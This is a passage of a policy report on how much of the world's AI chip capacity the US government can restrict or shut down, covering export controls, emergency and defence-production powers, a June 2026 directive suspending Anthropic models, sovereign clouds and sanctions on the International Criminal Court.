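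| Share on US soil (*u*) | 72% | 68% to 78% | 79% to 84% |
| China's share (*c*) | 10% | 15% to 7% | 78% to 82% |
| US-run part of the rest (*s*) | 48% | 35% to 65% | 78% to 84% |
| All three together | | Least to most favourable | 74% to 88% |

Changing any single input shifts the central estimate of 81% by no more than about three percentage points. This is partly because each extra point of capacity on US soil adds only about half a point to the total, since American companies would probably have run about half of that capacity anyway. The 48% estimate is weak, but errors in it have a limited effect on the total because it applies to less than a fifth of the world's chips.

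Ownership data provide an independent check on the 81% estimate. American companies must own at least 71%, the share held by the five hyperscalers. They cannot own much more than 92%, because Chinese customers hold just over 5% and smuggled chips make up about 3%. The estimate is about midway between these limits. Ignoring the difference between owning chips and running them, it implies that other American companies hold about 10% of the total.

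These figures measure capacity by peak 8-bit arithmetic. The US share is probably higher for running AI agents, because newer chips have a larger advantage there than they do in 8-bit arithmetic, and the United States has received more than its usual share of the newest deliveries.

### Which powers apply to which chips

"Within reach" means something different for each group. The ranges in this table combine the extreme values of all three inputs, so they are wide for the two middle groups.

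| Where the capacity is | Share of world capacity | Refuse new chips | Restrict use | Stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On US soil | 72% (68–78%) | Not through export rules on domestic sales | Yes, with a suitable legal basis | Yes, with a suitable legal basis |
| Abroad, US-run | 9% (2–16%) | Yes, by export rule | Yes, by export rule or order to the operator | Probably, by order to the operator |
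| Abroad, run by others | 9% (2–16%) | Yes, for American chips | Mainly through conditions on new chips | Only indirectly, by withholding further chips |
| In China | 10% (7–15%) | Partly | No | No |

Washington uses export controls more than any other power, but they have the least effect where most of the chips are. They do not cover servers shipped within the United States, such as from a factory in Texas to a data centre in Ohio. In the first half of 2026, at most 22% of new capacity went to places where export licensing could have stopped it, and that 22% includes chips that China made for itself. The government needs a different law to act on the other 78%.

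The power to stop the use of AI chips has the widest potential scope, because about 81% of capacity is either on US soil or under an American operator. This power is largely untested, as no comparable order has yet shut down a large part of the world's AI chips. The nearest precedent, the June 2026 model directive, lasted eighteen days. Concentrated ownership would make such an order easier to enforce, because the government could reach most of the capacity through five companies.

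The US government's main power over the 9% of capacity that other companies run abroad is to refuse new chips, and this can work even before BIS rejects any applications. After the November 2026 remote-access rule came out, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to seldon.report. Banks also withheld about $500 million in credit from a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Neither action switched off installed chips, but world capacity is growing so fast that a long halt in shipments would quickly shrink this group's 9% share.

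## Data centres on US soil and the law for restricting them

About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity is on US soil, where federal agents could enter a data centre and cut its power without asking any other government. They would still need legal authority, and Congress has never passed a law specifically for shutting down AI chips or deciding who may use them. A president who wanted to close or take over an American company's data centre would need a statute authorising it. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to stop an imminent strike from halting production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure less than two months later because Congress had not authorised it.

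The laws that might be used to restrict data centres on US soil are export control law, emergency economic powers, the Defense Production Act, and newer federal and state rules on the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Congress wrote the first three for other purposes.

### The June 2026 model directive

Export control law is the power the government has used to take AI models out of service, through the June 2026 model directive on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos is unusually good at finding security holes in software. Anthropic had therefore released it in April only to selected companies and agencies, to let them repair their own systems first, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5, which Anthropic says has stronger safeguards, was open to the public.

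The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. The legal scholar Rozenshtein sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

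The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a customer's legal complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The licence requirement did not cover Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice. Its other models stayed available.

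Access returned in stages. Mayer Brown reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. All the partners were American organisations, and Fable remained unavailable. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable became available worldwide again the next day, while Anthropic and the government were still arranging wider access to Mythos. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to conditions that included proactively looking for security risks and addressing them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the two sides settled the matter through private letters. Other developers therefore cannot tell what would trigger such an order or what would satisfy the government afterwards.

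### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department has long used "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented among such letters, because it covered every foreign national worldwide. The directive was lawful only if export law controlled the models and giving people access to them counted as exporting them, and both points are doubtful.

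Export rules cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item. A model's weights (its trained parameters) fit the definition best, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run a copy. A rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. When a customer uses Fable over the internet, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign staff but not its customers, and Rozenshtein warns that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

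Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a dangerous answer from the model is itself controlled technology. This avoids the problem with weights, since the answer does reach the user. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Commerce restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

BIS told companies in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. The government's best counterargument is probably that remote access allows "distillation", in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If a rival can extract a model's abilities this way, giving it access may amount to handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's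 source code from the compiled version, yet the rules do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access that its supporters evidently thought it lacked.

A court could have stopped the directive, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary statutory review of agency action, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made the first argument when it sued on 23 June. A constitutional challenge could rest on free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, but that restricting access to a running model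 would be a "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it occurs, which courts rarely allow. Commerce withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued, so Anthropic did not need a ruling to get its models back.

### What happened to the chips

The directive shows that the government can stop a particular use of US computing capacity within hours with an order to one company. The order did not take any chips out of use. Anthropic's other models kept running, and the letter did not prevent the company from moving them onto the servers Fable had used.

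The method also works only when a model or its weights reach foreigners or leave the country. If an American company trained a model in Texas with a staff made up entirely of US citizens, it would not be exporting anything to a foreign person until it released the model or sent the weights abroad, so a letter like the one of 12 June would not affect the training run. Commerce could disrupt a company with many foreign researchers by barring them from the weights, but the company could continue with the rest of its staff. Similarly, a developer that had verified its customers' nationality in advance could have kept serving Americans. Chatham House makes a related criticism, that restricting models just before release does not slow their development. Export control law can therefore quickly interrupt a service with customers around the world, but it is poorly suited to stopping training in the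 United States.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. An order can take effect the same day, but the transaction has to involve a foreign interest. The Act is therefore much better suited to restricting a Chinese company's account with an American cloud provider than to restricting an American company's own training run. The Treasury already uses it to ban providing certain cloud services to Russia, and President Biden used it in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies.

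The Harvard Law Review essay considers IEEPA an even weaker basis than export law for the model directive, partly because Congress prohibited its use against "informational materials". Federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

IEEPA is also the basis for a customer-identification rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024. It would make US cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could then order providers to restrict or close the accounts of particular foreign customers, or of customers in particular countries. The rule would mainly let the government see who uses rented chips, which it otherwise learns only if providers cooperate or it investigates. It would not cover American customers or companies that use their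 own chips, and it is not binding because it is only a proposal.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the government power over domestic computing capacity itself, because it requires no foreign connection. The president, or a department acting on the president's behalf, can make companies fill defence orders before those of other customers. For instance, a cloud provider might have to run the military's computing jobs before those of its commercial customers. This would give the government limited control over the capacity, while the company's own staff continued to run the data centre.

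The Act also lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation order can, for example, prohibit the use of selected facilities or divert them to another purpose, so in principle it could idle a data centre. But the order has to serve national defence, and to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence. Using an order to stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous would apply a law about securing supplies to a quite different purpose, and the company could ask a court to block the order on that ground. The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

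So far, the government has used the Act on AI mainly to collect information. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used it to require companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. About 100,000 H100 chips running at their ordinary 16-bit speed would reach the cluster threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

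### Voluntary federal review and state laws

Ten days before the model directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government asks developers to let it examine their most capable models before release. The government can examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of what the models can do, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

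The order creates no power to block anything. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that section 3(c) rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Yet on 26 June, while Fable was still off, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Two think tanks with very different politics, the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress, describe the result as a de facto licensing system. That seems a fair description of the incentives, because a developer can legally refuse a request to delay but now knows that Commerce may send an export control letter the same evening.

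Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has since finished the detailed framework for these reviews but had not published it by mid-October. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered.

The standards in state laws are public, but the laws have less immediate force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, adds annual independent audits from 2028. These laws regulate the companies that develop models, not data centres as such. The federal government may override them. President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025,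 and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

| Power | What it can require | Who acts, and how fast | Main legal obstacle | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control law | A licence before foreigners get access | Commerce, within hours | Remote use may not be an export | June 2026 model directive |
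| IEEPA | An end to dealings that involve a foreign interest | President, then Treasury or Commerce, within a day | Foreign link needed; exception for informational materials | Limits on investment in Chinese AI |
| Customer-identification rule | Identity checks, reports and account closures | Cloud providers, once Commerce makes the rule final | Same limits as IEEPA | None |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence work, allocation of facilities, reports | President or a department, in days or weeks | Need for a defence purpose | Reporting duty, 2023–2025 |
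| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory | Developers, up to 30 days before early release | Order itself rules out licensing | Review of new models |
| State frontier-AI laws | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Developers, on fixed deadlines | Federal law may override them | In force in California |

### Bills that would add a power to halt

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, officials could keep a model off the market only when they foresaw an imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

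Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce. To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) places in Washington, D.C. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

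Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits, since the draft sets no standards for them. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

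In June, Commerce acted in one evening, and Anthropic received only verbal evidence. Under the draft, officials would instead have had to prove an imminent catastrophe to a judge. If Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, the officials would almost certainly have lost. If Sacks's account was correct, they might have won, but Fable would probably have stayed online while the court heard the evidence.

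The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would also require outside evaluation, but its evaluators would need a licence. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press. The Remote Access Security Act would remove the main legal weakness of the June directive if the Senate passed it too, though the directive would still depend on foreign users.

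All of these bills concern models, developers or foreign access. A power to stop large training runs would be quite different. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines a legal ceiling on the size of training runs, records of who holds and rents chips, and hardware that can enforce the ceiling. It mentions 10²⁵ operations as one possible initial ceiling. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass that in about 28 hours at its theoretical peak, and perhaps three days in practice. Officials who learned of such a run only after it began would be unlikely to get a court order in time, so they would need to know about the cluster and its user beforehand. The ceiling would also need regular revision because better training methods achieve the same results with fewer operations.

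### Whether Washington should have a standing power

Much of the case for a standing power comes from what happened without one. The privacy association IAPP argues that the government probably cut off foreign nationals only because export control was the one legal tool immediately available. A law about dangerous models could have addressed the jailbreak directly, without making access depend on nationality. Rozenshtein argues that Congress has to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for Data Innovation adds that developers may share less about their models' weaknesses if they fear this will prompt a government recall.

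Opponents doubt that such a power would stay narrow. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that all software has vulnerabilities, so the government would always have a reason to use the power. Anthropic similarly warned in June that the government's standard, applied consistently, would stop nearly all new frontier releases. The International Center for Law & Economics worries in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even voluntary review could favour established companies and give future administrations too much influence over developers.

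Political misuse is also a serious concern. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over being designated a "supply chain risk", and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. A mistaken shutdown can also do harm. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that the directive hurt people using the models to defend computer systems.

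These objections are strong against a power that officials can use at their own discretion. They are weaker as a defence of the present situation, because the government has already shown that it can take a model offline without a clear legal standard. The harder choice is between acting quickly and having a judge check the decision. Commerce's letter took effect within hours without that check, while the process in Anthropic's draft includes it but might be too slow for a real emergency. Congress could partly reconcile the two by allowing a short emergency order that expires after a few days unless a court extends it. Even that would be of little use for restricting training runs unless the government also knew who was using the largest clusters.

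## Data centres abroad that US companies run

American companies run data centres abroad that hold an estimated 9% of the world's AI computing capacity. Federal agents cannot enter these sites, but the companies have their headquarters, senior staff and much of their property in the United States. The government can therefore give the parent company an order and hold it responsible for carrying that order out overseas.

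### From an order in Washington to a server abroad

Suppose the US government wanted an American cloud company to stop a customer from using AI chips in Frankfurt. This would take four steps:

1. An agency orders the parent company to stop serving the customer, for example under export control or sanctions law.
2. The parent decides to obey, because it could otherwise face heavy fines and its executives could face prosecution.
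3. The parent closes the account through its control plane, or tells its German subsidiary to close it.
4. The customer loses access. The chips keep running and can serve someone else.

If engineers in Seattle can close the account themselves, the US government needs no help from anyone in Germany. Otherwise, it depends on the German subsidiary's staff, whom it cannot easily punish and who must follow German law.

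The host state can interrupt this process with a conflicting order, for example if a German court tells the subsidiary to honour the customer's contract. Some governments have also passed "blocking statutes", which forbid companies to comply with certain foreign laws. The EU's 1996 statute covers listed US sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran, and also applies to American companies' European subsidiaries.

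The EU statute leaves a company with a large American business some room to obey the US government, as a case about an Iranian bank shows. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, cut off phone and internet service to Bank Melli's Hamburg branch. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute applies even when no US authority has contacted the company. But it also told national courts to consider whether keeping the contract would cost the company disproportionately. The statute would apply to a US order about AI chips only if the EU added the relevant US law to the statute's list.

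Local staff could also refuse to carry out an order. This matters only if the parent company cannot operate the systems remotely. If it can, it could revoke the staff's passwords and do the work itself.

Separate ownership limits US control more than separate incorporation does. If a European company owns the site and only licenses American software, the US government has no American operator to instruct. Many US sanctions bind an American company's foreign branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. However, the parent's American staff generally may not help a subsidiary with business they could not do themselves, and a cloud subsidiary usually needs their help every day.

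### The study of 775 projects

The main evidence on how many foreign data centres American companies run is Richardson and colleagues' dataset of 775 projects. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If this produced nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked all the data by hand and found existing and planned projects in 123 countries.

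The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. Chip counts were public for few projects, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. A $10 billion campus therefore counts a thousand times as much as a $10 million server room. The projects had a combined value of $360 billion.

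| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, in China and abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other companies in their home country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the data centre projects, but they run many of the most expensive ones. In 26 countries, American-run projects accounted for some of the investment value and Chinese-run projects for none, while the reverse was true in eight countries. Chinese companies' projects outside China made up only 1% of total investment value.

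The paper's estimate that foreign operators control about 53% of the value is slightly too high. It adds all of the Chinese companies' 5% to the American 48%, although most of that 5% is in China itself. The table implies about 49%, nearly all of it American.

The largest gap in the data is that projects accounting for 36% of the value have no identified operator. The US share is 48% if none of those projects has an American operator and 84% if all of them do. Among projects with a known operator it is 75%, and using that figure would raise the share of world capacity on US soil or under US operators from 81% to about 86%. But the unidentified operators may well differ from the known ones. Richardson and colleagues suggest that some of the projects with no identified operator were still at the planning stage and had not announced one.

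The study's data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. If the world's AI capacity has grown 2.6-fold a year since then, nearly nine-tenths of today's chips are newer than the study. Some of them are in projects that the dataset lists as planned, but plans often change, and about 12% of the projects had already run into delays, cancellations or similar trouble.

The search method may also have skewed the results. A question about "sovereign" projects probably turns up more government schemes than ordinary commercial cloud regions, which would understate the American share. On the other hand, the starting list of American operators included Equinix, which mainly rents out space where customers install their own servers. The US government could order Equinix to end a lease, but Equinix could not close a user's account on servers that its customer owns.

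Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government may have a legal claim over 76% of the world's computing capacity, or 80% of the capacity in AI data centres. They started from Synergy's figure that 54% of capacity is on US soil, so their totals are probably too low for AI chips.

American companies had some role, whether as operator, funder, owner or hardware supplier, in projects with 93% of the AI investment value, but they operated projects with only 56%. For much of the difference, the US government could put pressure on a supplier or an investor but could not give orders to the site's operator.

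### The CLOUD Act

The US government has tested its authority over American companies' foreign operations most thoroughly in disputes about data. In 2013 federal prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails stored on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that the warrant did not extend abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, and the Court then dismissed it as moot.

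The CLOUD Act covers data stored anywhere, as long as the data are in the provider's "possession, custody, or control". Storing data on a foreign subsidiary's servers therefore offers little protection from US demands if the parent company has access to those servers.

The CLOUD Act gives providers one specific way to object to a demand for data. They can ask a court to cancel it if the customer is not American and disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements. *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum* (Whyman, 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that talks with the EU had not produced one by December 2025. Under EU data protection law, a foreign court order does not by itself justify handing over personal data unless an international agreement covers it. US law can therefore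 require a provider in Europe to hand over data that EU law forbids it to disclose.

Such conflicts seem to be rare in practice. Whyman notes that the Justice Department's stated policy is to ask the customer for data before asking the cloud provider. Amazon says no request has led it to give the US government content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. Even if the government rarely uses this power, the law still allows it to.

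The CLOUD Act is only a partial precedent for controlling AI chips. To comply with it, a company can copy a file from the United States without interrupting anyone's work. Cutting off a customer does immediate and visible damage, so the customer and the host government have much more reason to resist.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The US government came closer to cutting off a customer abroad when it sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. President Trump signed the executive order imposing the sanctions on 6 February 2025. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked the account, which caused alarm across Europe.

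The best source for the company's version is Microsoft's statement to Danish media. In it, Microsoft described "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" after a process that began in February, and said it was in touch with the court throughout. It added, "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." Microsoft thus confirmed that Khan lost the account but did not say who had closed it.

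Other accounts differ on who closed Khan's account. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports that Microsoft denied doing so and argued that the court had moved his email to Proton. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account and said it had made the decision in consultation with the court. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later apologised to a committee of the British Parliament for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode, but still maintained that decisions about users' access were the court's.

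The US sanctions order was almost certainly the reason an official in the Netherlands lost his Microsoft account, whoever closed it. Apparently no order was addressed to Microsoft by name. But the rest of the court kept its services, so the episode does not show that the US government could shut down a whole institution's computing.

On 9 October 2026 the government went much further and sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself, when the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added it to its main blacklist. Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October 9, 2026* (2026) relays the State Department's explanation that this blocks all the court's property held by "U.S. persons", subject to licences and exceptions. On the same day, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), OFAC issued General License 14, which authorises certain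 transactions "Related to Telecommunications and Enterprise Software".

The licence lets American IT companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining the court's business software, and it has no end date. These details come from *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik of a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, and they are consistent with the licence's official title.

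The licence is strong evidence that the sanctions could have stopped these services, since companies would hardly need permission otherwise. OFAC can amend or withdraw a general licence at any time, so the ICC depends on an exception that Washington controls. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes the court as facing a six-month ultimatum. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three ICC judges are suing to overturn the sanctions against them and the executive order behind those sanctions. An American court may therefore limit this power.

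The campaign also affected non-American companies. In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would sanction organisations that work with the court (Quell, 2026, *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension*). By September, the Dutch cloud provider ProcoliX had given up its contracts with the court because it feared sanctions, the Russian trade outlet CNews reported in *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). A European operator that relies on American banks, software or customers can therefore be nearly as vulnerable as an American one.

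The International Criminal Court had by then decided to stop using IT systems from companies under US jurisdiction, according to another CNews article, *Больше никакой Америки* (2026). Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reported that Microsoft had ended the relationship. That claim comes from a single defence lawyer, quoted by the Russian news agency TASS, who may have been describing the court's own departure.

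The same kind of sanction could work against a foreign AI developer. If OFAC blacklisted one, every American cloud company would have to close the developer's accounts unless a licence allowed otherwise. The government would not need to know which data centres the developer was using.

### What sovereign clouds separate

American providers have responded to these fears with "sovereign clouds", which put some of the service under local control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey, divides them into clouds that the provider runs, clouds that a local partner runs, and clouds with no connection to the provider's global network.

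Encryption keys are the easiest part of a cloud service to separate from the company that runs it. Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep their keys elsewhere and revoke Microsoft's access to readable data, but Microsoft still runs the machines and can stop the service.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, a €7.8 billion project, also has its own staff and legal entity. German subsidiaries own it, and only EU residents working in the EU operate it. According to Whyman, Amazon says the cloud will have "no critical dependencies on non-EU infrastructure" and keeps a copy of the source code in Europe. The cloud should therefore keep working if it loses its connection to the United States. But Amazon still owns the subsidiaries outright, and an owner can normally instruct or replace managers. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore judge that the cloud offers narrower legal protection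 than clouds run by local partners.

France requires separate ownership for some sensitive data. To obtain SecNumCloud certification, a provider must be at least 61% EU-owned and "immune" from non-EU laws. Google therefore licenses its technology to S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, and Microsoft does the same with Bleu, a venture of Capgemini and Orange. A US order to Google or Microsoft would not bind the French operator, but the US government could order either company to stop providing updates and support.

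Updates are the hardest part of a cloud to separate from the US company that runs it. A cloud platform's huge body of software needs constant repair, and its security weakens if the repairs stop. European engineers could in principle take over with a local copy of the source code, but only if they knew the system well enough to maintain it. Even a fully disconnected cloud eventually needs new software and spare parts.

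| Cloud | Who runs it | What still comes from the US company | Probable effect of a US order to stop service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Nearly everything except the customer's keys | Service stops unless a court suspends the order |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | EU residents employed by Amazon's subsidiaries | Ownership, new software | Amazon has to comply, but local managers or courts could delay or prevent a shutdown |
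| Bleu and S3NS | French-controlled companies | Licensed software and updates | Service continues but deteriorates without updates |
| Disconnected clouds, such as Google's air-gapped version | Usually local staff with security clearance | New software, parts and support | No immediate shutdown, then gradual decline |

### Whether the providers' promises would hold

Microsoft has made the most explicit promise to resist government orders. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, said the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" any order to suspend its European cloud operations, including in court, Fortune reported. Microsoft also promised to write this commitment into its contracts, store source code in Switzerland and arrange for European providers to continue its services if necessary. The promise has some credibility because Microsoft fought the Dublin warrant for more than four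 years.

A promise to contest an order is weaker than a promise to disobey it, because the order would normally remain in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspended it. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the June 2026 model directive, too little time to obtain a ruling. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that Microsoft and Amazon, by promising to go to court, have implicitly admitted that their technical controls do not remove US jurisdiction.

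Critics call this "sovereignty washing" because the provider advertises independence while the customer becomes more reliant on its technology. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the products give customers more control over data and operations, but often change the form of their dependence on American companies without ending it. Switching providers may not reduce that dependence much, because the strongest competitors are also American.

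Whyman thinks governments are overreacting. He argues that sovereign clouds cost more, slow innovation and are technically no more secure than ordinary ones. He would rather governments made it easier to move their work between providers. He cites an estimate that restrictive European rules could cause annual losses of €29 billion to €610 billion, but that range is too wide to give much idea of the actual cost. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, also think almost no country can be completely independent, and they recommend spreading the risk among suppliers and partners. Their institutions, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, disclose donations from several of the American cloud companies concerned.

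An American company would probably comply with a US government order covering the clouds it owns and runs abroad, at least when the order concerns a single customer. Microsoft, for example, would have little reason to risk prosecution at home over one account. But an order to suspend service to a whole allied country would threaten the company's entire business there. The company would have strong reason to fight it, and the host government could take over the data centre buildings.

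Sovereign clouds probably limit the US government's control over only a small part of the AI capacity that American companies run abroad. They cost more and are more complicated to operate than ordinary clouds, and their buyers are mostly governments and regulated industries with sensitive data. A company that rents thousands of chips to train a model has much less reason to pay extra for one.

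## Facilities that depend on US export permission

Almost every advanced AI chip falls under US export law, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan, so federal officials can decide whether a large data centre in Abu Dhabi gets its chips. This gives the US government influence over the foreign companies that run about 9% of the world's AI computing capacity outside the United States and China. It cannot give these companies orders, but most of them want more chips.

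### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

US export law covers goods that are in the United States or originate there, and the foreign direct product rule extends it to some goods made abroad. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it, or if the factory's essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. The rule brings an Nvidia chip under US law even if the chip goes from a factory in Taiwan to a server maker in Malaysia and then to Abu Dhabi without entering the United States.

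The foreign direct product rule has several versions for different kinds of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists the American input, the foreign product, and the destination or user for each. The version for certain spacecraft items applies only when they are going to arms-embargoed or similarly restricted countries, while the version for advanced chips covers every destination. Morrison Foerster calls it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026, when it repealed most of the January 2025 rule on AI chips.

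Almost any advanced chip has the American input needed to bring it under US export law. Nvidia's engineers design chips with software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and TSMC makes chips using machines from three other American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. An Emirati company that designed its own AI chip and had TSMC make it would probably come under US law too.

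A company that designs an AI chip in its own country cannot easily avoid US export controls by passing the chip off as something else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer has approved status or other evidence rebuts the presumption. In November, BIS reduced the ways to rebut it for designers in countries where AI chip exports require a licence.

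### Which chips are powerful enough

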